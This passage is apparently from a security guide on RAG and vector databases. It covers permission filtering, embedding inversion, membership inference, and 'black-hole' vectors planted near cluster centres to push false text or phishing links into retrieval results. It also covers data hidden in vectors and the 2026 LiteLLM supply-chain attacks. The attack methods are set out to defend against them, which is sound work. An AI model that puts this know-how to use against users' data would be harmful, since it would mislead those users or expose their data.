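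After updating, the operator should repeat the login test on the main ports and on port 9091. Only the monitoring system needs port 9091, so a firewall rule can limit access to that machine.

### Document permissions in RAG

A database login usually identifies the connecting application, not the employee who asked the question. Suppose the company with the leave-policy chatbot also loads its personnel files into the database. If the chatbot searches everything, an employee who asks about sick leave may get an answer based on a colleague's medical certificate.

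The usual solution is to store permissions as metadata. When the loading program cuts a document into chunks, it labels each chunk with the groups that may read the original, such as "all staff" or "personnel department". When an employee asks a question, the application looks up the employee's groups and accepts only chunks with a matching label. It should treat a chunk without a label as forbidden, since the label may be missing because of an error.

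The application has to take the employee's groups from their login. If the browser or the model supplies them, a user may be able to change them. Telling the model not to reveal confidential text is not enough, because the text is already in the prompt and a cleverly worded question may bring it out.

Applications that save answers for reuse need the same check. Otherwise, if a manager's question produces an answer from restricted files, the next person who asks the same question can receive that answer from the cache.

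### Filtering before or after the search

The application can apply permissions before the search, so that the database considers only permitted chunks, or after it, by discarding forbidden chunks from the results. Filtering after the search is easy to add to an existing system, but it works badly for users who have permission to read only a small share of the chunks.

Suppose an employee is allowed to read 2% of a million chunks, and permission is unrelated to relevance. The ten nearest chunks will include an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 that the employee can read. The chance that all ten are forbidden is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 82%, so most searches would return nothing the employee can read.

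If 2% of the chunks are permitted, the application has to fetch about 500 (10 ÷ 0.02) to get an average of ten permitted chunks. Nearly half of such searches would still yield fewer than ten. To be 95% sure of getting at least ten, the application has to fetch nearly 800.

People are often allowed to read the documents relevant to their questions. Personnel staff, for example, mostly ask about personnel matters and have access to those files, so the permission check removes fewer of their search results. It removes more when someone asks about a subject that is closed to them.

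Filtering first avoids the shortage. The employee's 2% comes to 20,000 chunks, and a modern processor can compare a question with all of them in a few milliseconds, which makes the search exact. If the filter leaves several hundred thousand chunks, there are too many to compare one by one, so the database has to use its index, where forbidden vectors may be the only links between permitted ones. Some databases pass through the forbidden vectors without returning them, and Qdrant adds extra links for metadata fields that the operator has marked for filtering.

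pgvector can surprise people here. A query with a permission condition looks as if it filters first, but with an HNSW index PostgreSQL searches the index and then applies the condition. The search considers 40 candidates by default, which leaves our employee with 0.8 results. This is safe, because the forbidden rows never leave the database, but recall suffers. Since version 0.8.0, operators can have pgvector continue the search until it has enough results.

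A provider can also build a separate index for each tenant:

| Method | Safety | Speed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Forbidden text stays in the database, unless the application forgets the filter | Fast when few chunks remain, slower for large groups | Complete if the database compares every permitted chunk |
| Filter afterwards in the application | The application handles forbidden text, which can end up in logs | Fast for ten results, slow for hundreds | Poor for people who may read little |
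| One index for each tenant | A forgotten filter can't mix tenants, but a wrongly chosen index can | Fast, though each index takes memory | As good as in any unfiltered search |

Separate indexes work well for customers who share no documents, but less well for employees of one company, because their groups overlap. An employee in six groups would need to search six indexes, and a document open to three groups would need three copies. A provider that serves several companies can combine the methods by giving each company its own index and filtering by group within it.

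### When permissions change

The labels in the database are a copy, so they go out of date. If the loading program updates them at 2 a.m. every night and a manager restricts a file at 9 a.m., the chatbot can keep quoting the file for 17 hours.

If chunks are labelled with groups instead of names, nothing in the database has to change when an employee moves to another department, provided that the application looks up the employee's groups for each question. Changing which groups can read a document still requires new labels on all its chunks. If that update fails halfway, some chunks keep their old labels and can stay readable to groups that have lost access, so the program should compare the number of chunks it changed with the number in the document.

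For sensitive documents, the application can also check the user's permissions in the original system for each of the ten chunks it is about to use. This catches recent permission changes, but adds ten small requests to every question, or fewer if several chunks come from one file. The check works only in addition to the filter before the search, because on its own it would cause the same shortage of results as any other filter after the search.

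### Deletion and backups

Deleting a document from the database requires finding all its chunks, so each chunk needs the original document's ID in its metadata. The loading program should also check regularly for chunks whose original no longer exists. Otherwise, the chatbot can keep using the contents of a personnel file in its answers after the file has been deleted.

Many databases hide a deleted record at first and remove the data later, during maintenance. PostgreSQL, for example, keeps deleted rows on disk until a process called vacuum clears them. Until then, a chatbot can't find the record, but someone who copies the disk might. An operator with a legal duty to erase data needs to know when that maintenance runs.

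A deleted document also survives in backups, for up to 30 days if the company keeps backups that long. A backup contains every tenant's text and enforces no permissions, so anyone who can read the file can read everything in it. It needs encryption, and fewer people should have access to it than to the database.

Restoring an old backup brings back deleted documents and old permissions. The company can keep a separate list of deletions and permission changes and apply it before letting users back in. It can rehearse this by deleting a test document, restoring yesterday's backup on a spare machine, applying the list, and checking that a search doesn't find the document.

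### The application's own account

Most RAG applications connect to the database through one service account that can read every document. The database can't distinguish one employee's query from another's, so it runs whatever query the application sends. If a developer forgets one filter in the application's code, anyone who uses that part of the chatbot can read the whole collection, as can anyone who steals the account's key.

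Splitting the account limits the damage. The chatbot only needs to read, so it can have a read-only key, while the loading program has a separate key that can write. The read-only key also stops an attacker who controls the chatbot from planting documents. A provider can give the application a different key for each customer if the database can limit keys to certain collections.

PostgreSQL can go further with row-level security, which makes the database apply the permissions itself. The application tells PostgreSQL which employee is asking, and PostgreSQL leaves out every row that the employee may not read, even if the programmer forgot to add a condition. Three mistakes can undo this:

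- The application connects as the owner of the table or as an administrator. PostgreSQL exempts both from the rules by default.
- The application reuses a connection without resetting the employee's name, so the next person inherits the previous person's rights.
- An attacker takes over the application and gives PostgreSQL someone else's name.

The first two risks are easy to test for. A tester puts a document containing an invented phrase in the personnel department's files, signs in as a member of that department, and asks the chatbot about the phrase. The tester then signs in as an ordinary employee and asks again, many times and alongside other users, so that the application reuses its connections. The phrase should never appear in the ordinary employee's answers, and a direct query through the application's own account, without any employee's name, should return no rows. No test removes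 the third risk, because an attacker who controls the application can wait for employees to ask questions and read the results. The application's machine therefore needs the same protection as the database.

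## What stored vectors reveal and how they can be tampered with

Since 2023, researchers have shown that attackers can often turn an embedding, which is a list of numbers, back into text. Some providers assume this is impossible, so they keep their documents on their own machines and send only the embeddings to a hosted vector database. Someone who can write to the database can also plant vectors that turn up in unrelated searches, or hide stolen data in vectors that look normal. Logins and permission filters reduce these risks, but they don't apply to a stolen backup or to the company that hosts the database.

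Many RAG systems store the text next to its vector, so an intruder can read it directly. Recovering text from vectors matters when the text is missing or encrypted, such as when the provider has deleted the documents but kept the embeddings.

Most of these attacks depend on cosine similarity, the usual measure of how close two embeddings are. To calculate it, a program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of the two vectors:

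cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The length of the vectors makes no difference.

### Turning a vector back into text

Early attacks recovered some of the words in a text but not their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method that can recover the whole text. Researchers call such attacks embedding inversion. This one works as follows:

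1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a model to guess a text from its vector.
2. The model makes a first guess at the text behind a stolen vector.
3. The attacker embeds the guess with the same embedding model and compares the result with the stolen vector.
4. A second trained model reads the guess, both vectors and the difference between them, and rewrites the guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the similarity stops rising. If it reaches exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original text.

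In one example, the original was a Wikipedia sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birth date and town, and a similarity of 0.85. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

The method recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia texts exactly. It needed up to 50 rounds of correction and kept several candidate texts in each round. With only one candidate, it recovered 41%. Training the slowest model took about two days on four GPUs, and embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and got a similar word-sequence score after one round of correction, 49.4 compared with the original 50.7.

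An inexact reconstruction can still do harm. Morris and colleagues also tested clinical notes containing invented patient names. They recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the full names.

### What attackers no longer need

The 2023 method needs a separate model for each embedding model and many queries to that embedding model. Later attacks avoid most of these requirements.

*ALGEN* (2025) trains its text generator on the attacker's own embedding model and public data. It then uses a few leaked samples to map the victim's vectors to the attacker's, whereas earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and 5 million. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method that works with any text embedding without training a model for it. The method recovers a text's main content but must query the embedding model. Zero2Text, a 2026 attack described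 in *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), also needs only query access. It has a language model propose sentences and keeps those whose embeddings fit best.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a program that learns to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's without seeing any text embedded by both. In two tests, the translated vector was closest to the correct match in 95% and 99% of cases. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim used could therefore translate stolen vectors into those of a familiar model and try to invert them there, so keeping the model's name secret is a weak defence.

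### When recovery works well

The length of a text matters most to whether attackers can recover it from its vector, because a vector has the same number of values whether it represents a sentence or a page. The table shows how often attackers recovered a text exactly.

| Text | Embedding model | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Web passages | OpenAI's ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 61% |
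| Web passages | OpenAI's ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8% |
| Health-related instructions | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 47% |
| General instructions | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 25% |

The last two rows come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), in which Elaasar and Lopes used the 2023 method on newer models. They allowed only five rounds of correction with a single candidate and ignored differences in capital letters and spacing, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others. Of the three embedding models they tested, OpenAI's leaked the most and the older GTR-base the least. Health questions may have been easy to recover because many begin with the same words, such as "What are the symptoms of". Short pieces of code were the hardest to recover.

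Chunks in a RAG system are often longer than any of these texts, which makes an exact copy unlikely, but the attacker still gets many of the words. At 81 tokens, only 8% of the reconstructions were exact, yet they scored 84 out of 100 for matching words. Morris and colleagues did not test texts longer than 128 tokens.

Some newer search systems treat a page as a picture and store about a thousand vectors for it, one for each small patch, instead of a single vector for the whole page. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, trained an image generator on 683,000 public pages to redraw a page from these vectors. The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words and 45% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms. When the researchers used each redrawn page as a search query, the original came first among 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. They also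 identified, from the vectors alone, which of 13 public models had produced them.

Storing a page's vectors in random order and merging similar vectors each cut word recovery to about 8%. Random order gave little lasting protection because each vector still carries traces of its position. After another model restored the order, the original page again came first in 93.5% of searches. The researchers found no equally successful way to recover merged vectors.

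### Testing whether a document is in the database

An attacker may only want to find out whether a database contains a certain document. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) call this membership inference in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG. If a personnel database contains a disciplinary letter about an employee, the letter's existence is sensitive even if nobody reads it. Liu, Zhang and Xiao cite a 2025 attack that needs only a chatbot's answers to 30 ordinary questions to infer whether a document is in its database.

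An attacker with stolen vectors can use a simpler test: embed a copy of the document and look for a stored vector with a similarity of almost 1. Because the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct any text, this also works for long documents, provided they are cut into the same chunks. The attacker can also fill in a standard letter with different names and test each version, much like guessing at prompts in a shared cache. Permission filters stop users who aren't allowed to read a document from testing for it through the chatbot, but they don't stop an attacker who has stolen the vectors.

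### Protecting the content of vectors

A defence against inversion has to remove the details used to reconstruct text while keeping those used for search. The simplest attempt is to add random noise to every number in a vector. In tests by Morris and colleagues, noise with a strength of 0.01 cut the reconstruction score, which measures matching word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, from 80 to 10. Search quality, measured from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.302 to 0.296. Ten times as much noise made both search and reconstruction fail.

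These figures overstate the protection that noise provides. In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested noise of the same strength on ten datasets and measured matching words as well as sequences. The word score fell from 0.91 to 0.40 on average, so an attacker could still learn a good deal. An attacker who trains on noisy vectors might learn even more.

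Feng and colleagues propose SHAQ, a system in which a language model writes questions that each document could answer. The database stores the embeddings of ten such questions instead of the document's own embedding, and a separate list links them to the document. The average word score fell to 0.27, or 0.34 when the attacker knew about the defence and combined several vectors. Average search quality fell from 0.431 to 0.415, although it improved on two datasets and fell by 0.075 on the worst.

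SHAQ needs ten times as many vectors, and a language model has to process every document. The low word score means only that any one question shares few words with the document. An attacker may still recover the stored questions, and a single one such as "Why did Anna Schmidt receive a warning?" would reveal the secret. In the researchers' own measurements, each document's ten questions together contained between 48% and 80% of its tokens. The provider should therefore store the list that links these questions somewhere other than the database host.

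### Secret transformations and encrypted search

Another approach is to transform every vector with a secret key. The transformation has to preserve the similarities between vectors, or search would stop working. Multiplying all vectors by a secret number preserves these similarities but protects nothing, because an attacker can undo it by rescaling every vector to a length of 1.

A secret rotation is harder to undo. It turns all vectors by the same angles, so the similarities between them stay the same. If each group of users has its own rotation, one group's queries no longer match another group's documents. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested several such schemes, which they call geometric access control. Without protection or a permission filter, every query in their test returned at least one document the user was not allowed to read, but no query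 did when the transformations were used.

But separating groups does not by itself hide their content. Nouyep and colleagues found that an attacker with 200 to 400 pairs of original and transformed vectors from another group could reverse the transformation well enough to reproduce at least eight of the ten original search results. The attacker could then try ordinary embedding inversion on the rest of the group's vectors. So few pairs are enough partly because real embeddings vary mainly in a limited number of directions. In the largest model tested, 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation in embeddings of 1,024 numbers each.

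With 200 to 1,800 pairs, depending on the scheme and the embedding model, the attacker could also create queries that match another group's documents. Even without pairs, the database host could sort the vectors by group almost perfectly, because each key leaves a recognizable pattern.

The attacks with pairs assume that a user works with the database host or otherwise obtains both versions of another group's vectors. This is a strong assumption, which Nouyep and colleagues use to test what protection remains, not to describe a normal situation. Changing the keys regularly would limit the number of useful pairs. A trusted server that checks each query before it reaches the database would stop forged queries.

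Distance-comparison-preserving encryption, which hides the numbers but lets the database compare distances, failed the tests in much the same way. Homomorphic encryption, which Mu and colleagues list among the defences for RAG, lets a server calculate with numbers without decrypting them. In principle it changes search results very little, but it is far slower than ordinary search.

| Defence | Effect on search | Remaining weakness |
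|---|---|---|
| Noise of strength 0.01 | Quality falls by about 2% | Many individual words are still recoverable |
| Secret scaling | None | Rescaling the vectors undoes it |
| Secret rotation with added noise | 5 to 9% of the top ten results change | A few hundred known pairs reveal the transformation |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 3 to 4% of the top ten results change | The same |
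| Stored substitute questions | Quality falls by about 4% on average | The questions can contain secrets |
| Homomorphic encryption | Little change in principle | Slow searches |

For most providers, the practical approach is to give vectors the same encryption, access limits and deletion dates as the text they came from. A chatbot needs the text of the nearest chunks but not their vectors, so the provider can also block requests for vectors. If the documents are too sensitive to give to a hosting company in plain text, their ordinary embeddings probably are too.

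### The black-hole attack

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker who doesn't know what users will ask can still plant vectors that appear in many search results. The attacker places these vectors near the centre of the stored data and can attach any text to them, such as false information or a link to a fake login page.

A small example shows why a central vector is retrieved too often. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns leave and one for how much it concerns pay. The database holds a leave policy at (1, 0) and a pay policy at (0, 1), and an attacker adds a vector at (1, 1). The table gives the cosine similarity of three questions to each vector.

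| Question | Leave policy (1, 0) | Pay policy (0, 1) | Planted vector (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly about leave (2, 1) | 0.89 | 0.45 | **0.95** |
| Mostly about pay (1, 2) | 0.45 | 0.89 | **0.95** |
| Almost only about leave (5, 1) | **0.98** | 0.20 | 0.83 |

The cosine similarity between the first question and the planted vector is (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√5 × √2) = 0.95. The planted vector ranks first for two questions, although its text may have nothing to do with leave or pay. It ranks lower only when the question is very close to a real document.

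Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, which makes the effect stronger. Two texts chosen at random differ a little in many directions, and these differences add up. The squared distance between them is typically about twice the squared distance from either one to the centre. Few texts have a neighbour closer to them than the centre is, and real texts almost never lie at the centre.

A single central point works less well in a large database with many subjects, so Li and colleagues divided the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors at the centre of each. The planted vectors increased the size of the database by 1% but made up 30% to 81% of the top ten results, depending on the dataset and the embedding model. At least one appeared in 46% to 95% of searches. In a question-answering system built on one of these databases, the accuracy score fell from 51.8 to 37.0.

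In one of the test databases, which held about 9 million documents, one percent is about 90,000 vectors, and an alarm on bulk uploads should catch an attacker inserting that many. In a company database of 20,000 chunks, 200 vectors would be enough.

The attacker doesn't have to see the database. Li and colleagues also collected public questions, embedded them with the victim's embedding model, grouped the resulting vectors into clusters, and planted vectors at the clusters' centres. On a database of 138 million documents, this method worked better than using the stored vectors, and 90% of searches returned at least one planted vector. The method worked poorly on four of 14 datasets, where the stored texts closely resembled the questions.

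To detect planted vectors, Li and colleagues searched the database with a sample of its own vectors and removed any that came up more than twice as often as the median. This worked well when the attacker had based the planted vectors on the stored ones. On one dataset, the planted share of the top ten results fell from 77% to 7%, and about 96% of the correct results remained. When the planted vectors were based on public questions, the share fell only from 93% to 92%, because those vectors lay near typical questions and the samples came from documents. Sampling real users' questions might work better, but that needs testing. Another defence, changing how the database calculates similarity, reduced the planted share to between 2% and 12% but lost 23% to 41% of the correct results.

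The attack works only if the attacker can choose the vector itself, which a provider can prevent. Someone who can only upload a document can't choose its vector, because the provider's software calculates the embedding. The provider should therefore refuse ready-made vectors and give write access only to the program that loads documents. Public datasets with ready-made embeddings are a particular risk. Li and colleagues poisoned three of them, and at least 93% of searches were affected. A provider that downloads such a dataset can discard the vectors and calculate its own from the text. The harmful text would remain, but it would appear mainly in searches on its own subject.

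### Data hidden in vectors

An insider can also use a vector database to smuggle data out of a company. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes an engineer who can load documents and read backups of the database, but can't copy confidential files without setting off an alarm. The engineer encodes the confidential data as small changes to the vectors. An accomplice who has the original vectors compares them with a backup and decodes the differences. Security software that scans documents and network traffic for confidential text would find only numbers.

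The method is slow. Wanger calculates that a vector of 3,072 numbers can hold at most 1,920 bytes, but changes that large would ruin search. The limit is about 290 bytes if search is to keep working reasonably well, so a one-megabyte file would need about 3,500 vectors. An insider who can copy a backup may have easier ways to steal data, although Wanger argues that a large direct export is more likely to attract attention.

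Wanger tested two standard programs for detecting unusual data, scoring them from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (perfect). They detected random noise well once it was strong enough to affect the search noticeably. On small rotations, they scored about 0.5 with every embedding model tested. Rotations that carried more data were easier to detect, and with 6,705 normal vectors for comparison, the better program scored at least 0.83 even for 64 bytes per vector. But an attacker who knew how a detector worked could make altered vectors look more normal than genuine ones. Wanger did not test whether such vectors could also carry data.

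### Signing vectors

Wanger proposes VectorPin, a system that attaches a signature to each vector. When a trusted program embeds a text, it hashes the text and the vector separately, signs both hashes together with the name of the embedding model, and stores the signature next to the vector. Before another program uses the vector, it recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. This reveals any later change to the vector or the text, and shows whether somebody used a different embedding model or signed with an unknown key.

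If the application rejects unsigned vectors, signatures also stop black-hole vectors that an attacker writes directly to the database. None of the seven products Wanger surveyed, including Chroma, Milvus, Qdrant and Weaviate, checks vectors this way by default. Wanger's company publishes VectorPin, so it has an interest in that finding, but the code is open for others to test.

Signatures have several limits:

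- They don't hide anything, so embedding inversion still works.
- An attacker who has the signing key can sign altered vectors.
- VectorPin doesn't prevent someone from copying a validly signed vector into another collection.
- Some databases compress vectors and return only an approximation, which would fail the check even if nobody had tampered with it.

The most serious limit is that signing may not stop the insider in Wanger's example, who can already write to the program that loads documents. If that person can change a vector before the program signs it, the altered vector will have a valid signature. Embedding and signing therefore have to happen together, in a program that the people who load documents can't change.

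A provider that keeps the original texts can check its vectors without signatures. It picks records at random, embeds their texts again with the same model, and compares the results with the stored vectors. Genuine pairs should have a similarity very close to 1, while a black-hole vector will usually be far from the embedding of the text attached to it. If 1% of the vectors are planted, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). The check can miss small rotations, because the provider has to allow for slight differences in the numbers the same model may give on different hardware.

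## Choosing, pinning and patching third-party packages

Providers choose only a small part of the software they install. When a developer runs `pip install` for a package, Python's installer also fetches the other packages it needs, called dependencies, and their dependencies in turn. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) names nine AI packages that bring in the gateway library LiteLLM this way, including CrewAI and DSPy. A company can therefore run LiteLLM without anyone there having chosen it.

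These packages run with the permissions of the program that uses them, so a malicious one can read that program's keys and documents. Updating quickly closes known flaws, but it makes a provider more likely to install a malicious release before anyone has noticed it.

### How attackers get into packages

Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a harder problem, in which attackers put malware into packages that people already use. A developer who types the right name still gets the malware. Attackers have reached such users in several ways:

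- **Stolen publishing rights.** PyPI accepts a new version from anyone who controls the project's account or holds its publishing key. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook recalls that an attacker took over the package ctx in 2022 by registering an expired domain. The maintainer's email address used that domain, so the attacker could reset the password.
- **Confused names.** In December 2022, test versions of PyTorch needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and pip preferred that copy. Linux users who installed a test version with pip between 25 and 30 December could receive a program that stole files from their machines.
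- **Build tools.** Projects use automated systems to test and publish their software. These systems fetch tools from other projects and often hold the publishing keys. In 2024, attackers got malware into Ultralytics, a package for image recognition, by injecting commands into its build scripts.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with a security tool. Trivy, made by Aqua Security, scans software for known flaws, and LiteLLM's build system ran it before each release. The attack went as follows:

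1. On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's add-on for GitHub, so a project that asked for an older version by its label could get malicious code anyway, according to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).
2. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version. The malicious copy read the build system's environment variables, which included the keys for publishing LiteLLM.
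3. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three causes, all weaknesses in their own company's release process. The company had not pinned the version of the Trivy scanner, all the build steps shared one environment, and the publishing keys stayed valid until someone revoked them. If the scan had run in an environment without publishing keys, the malicious scanner would have had none to steal.

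The two LiteLLM versions carried the same malware but started it differently. In 1.82.7, the malware was in the gateway's main file and ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 added a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files each time it starts and runs certain lines in them as code, so the malware ran with every Python program in that installation, including programs that never used LiteLLM.

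The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys and environment variables. It encrypted the data and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that looks official but did not belong to LiteLLM. It also installed a program that regularly checked for more code from the attackers to run. If the malware found suitable credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to take over every machine in the cluster.

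### Discovery and duration

A mistake in the malware exposed it by crashing the machine of an engineer at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research agents. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the startup file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine crashed. The engineer had not asked for the new version. An add-on in the code editor Cursor had installed it as a dependency.

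The engineer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the cause. Willison (2026) quotes from the transcript, in which Claude downloaded the package again in an isolated container and confirmed that it contained the malicious file. FutureSearch then reported it to PyPI. Meanwhile, the owner's account closed the public discussion on GitHub, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded it with messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled the maintainer's account as well. A project's own page may therefore be a poor source of news during an attack.

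Reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and many articles repeat that figure. PyPI, which blocked the package, reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. NHS England's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. PyPI's record is probably the best guide, and 40 minutes is clearly too short. Operators checking whether a build was at risk should use the wider period that LiteLLM recommends, from 10:39 to 16:00 UTC.

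The duration also explains why download counts differ. Willison (2026) reports that FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. PyPI's figure is about 780 a minute, compared with around 1,700 a minute for all versions of LiteLLM on a normal day. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch also examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions to be installed.

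### Victims

The official LiteLLM container image was safe because its developers had pinned the versions of its packages. The number of organisations that lost data is much less certain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company CloudSEK that 2,500 organisations and 430,000 automated build systems might have been exposed. These figures don't count confirmed thefts, and CloudSEK said they needed independent checking.

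Mercor was the first company to confirm publicly that the attack had affected it, according to SANS (2026), a security training organisation. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 TB from Mercor, including source code, video interviews and copies of passports. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected but, in the statements Fortune and The Record quote, did not confirm what the group had taken.

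Three days after the LiteLLM attack, the same campaign reached Telnyx, a package for telephone services. Investigators attribute the campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members.

### A second compromise in October

After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps and replaced its permanent PyPI key with short-lived ones. But on 21 October, attackers published a malicious version, 1.107.0, through LiteLLM's own release system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a leaked master key that nobody had revoked.

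The key gave access to an internal tool for AI agents. The tool proposed code changes using an unrestricted GitHub token from the organisation owner's account. The attackers stole this token on 10 October and used it to run programs in the build system that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attackers redirected the release system to their own copy of the code, started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

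Short-lived publishing keys couldn't prevent the October attack, because LiteLLM's real release system requested them. LiteLLM acknowledges that the same system "built, signed and published" the malware, so the signature didn't help either. A valid signature shows which system released a package, but not whether an attacker controlled that system. The container images were also malicious this time, although installing from them had been safe in March.

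The malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0 again used Python's startup files (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*). Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attackers were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

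### The same flaw in different projects

Honest developers also put flaws into packages, often the same ones as other developers. Dong and colleagues collected 251 published flaws in AI software, spread over 18 projects, and found enough detail about 232 of them to compare how they worked. These were the most common patterns that crossed from one project to another:

| Pattern | Flaws | Projects |
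|---|---|---|
| Requests that exhaust a server's memory or processors | 16 | 4 |
| Ways around a login or permission check | 13 | 4 |
| Servers that fetch any address a user supplies | 11 | 7 |
| Unsafe deserialization of model files | 9 | 5 |

The same flaw can appear in two programs even when neither copied the other's code. LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, both used for fine-tuning, have similar web panels where a user enters a file location. LLaMA-Factory's panel passes the location from function to function until the program opens the file unsafely. The ms-swift panel puts the location into a command that starts a separate program, which opens the file in the same unsafe way.

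Many tools for finding repeated flaws look for similar code, and these two programs have little in common there. Other tools follow the calls from one function to the next, but in ms-swift that trail ends where the panel starts the separate program. Dong and colleagues therefore built InfraScope, which uses language models to look for the same mistake in a different form:

1. One agent describes the known flaw: where an attacker's data enters, how it reaches the dangerous function, and which check is missing. It also divides the program under examination into parts according to what they do.
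2. A second agent searches first the parts that do the same job as the flawed ones, then the parts connected to them.
3. A third checks each suspected flaw and, where possible, tries to trigger it in an isolated container.

InfraScope started from eight known flaws, examined 20 projects and reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. It found about 4% fewer real flaws than Claude Code with the same starting information, but used less than a seventh as many tokens. Together, this work and a separate study of the agent OpenClaw found more than 20 previously unknown flaws, 11 of which developers have acknowledged.

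Dong and colleagues deliberately chose similar projects, so their results don't show how common such repeats are in AI software generally. But the method takes little effort, and attackers can use it too. Once somebody publishes a flaw in one inference server or training program, operators of similar software should assume others are already looking for the same flaw in theirs.

### What a component list misses

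A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every package in a program, with its version. Scanners compare the list with databases of published flaws. When an advisory appears, operators can also use the list to find which machines need an update, including those that have the package only as a dependency.

The comparison works by matching names. SGLang's developers adapted the file behind the ShadowMQ flaw from vLLM, but a component list for SGLang doesn't include vLLM. A scanner would find the flaw only after somebody had discovered it in SGLang and published it under that name. The same applies to flaws in independently written code, such as ms-swift's panel. A list can also leave out software bundled inside a package, such as the video decoder in OpenCV that made vLLM vulnerable.

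Operators can find some repeated flaws by reading each serious advisory for the cause of the flaw as well as the product name. If the cause is a call to `recv_pyobj`, a programmer can search the source code of every other component for the same call. This takes a few minutes and finds direct copies, but not flaws that depend on how several functions work together.

The component list can also miss software that has since been deleted. A build system may install a package, use it for a minute and then delete the whole environment, but a malicious package can steal keys in that time. After the March attack, LiteLLM published programs that search old build logs for the two malicious versions. Providers should therefore keep their build logs and save a component list for each build as well as for the finished product.

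### When to wait and when to patch

Security researchers usually find malware in popular packages within hours, so a provider that waits a few days before installing a new release avoids most of it. The same delay is dangerous when the release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

| Case | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Malicious upload to removal from PyPI | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
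| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Malicious upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | Malicious upload to quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| torchtriton, December 2022 | First to last day of risk | 5 days |
| LMDeploy's image-fetching flaw | GitHub's main listing to an attack on a decoy | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| Ray's browser flaw | Release of the fix to CISA's notice of attacks | Almost 9 months |

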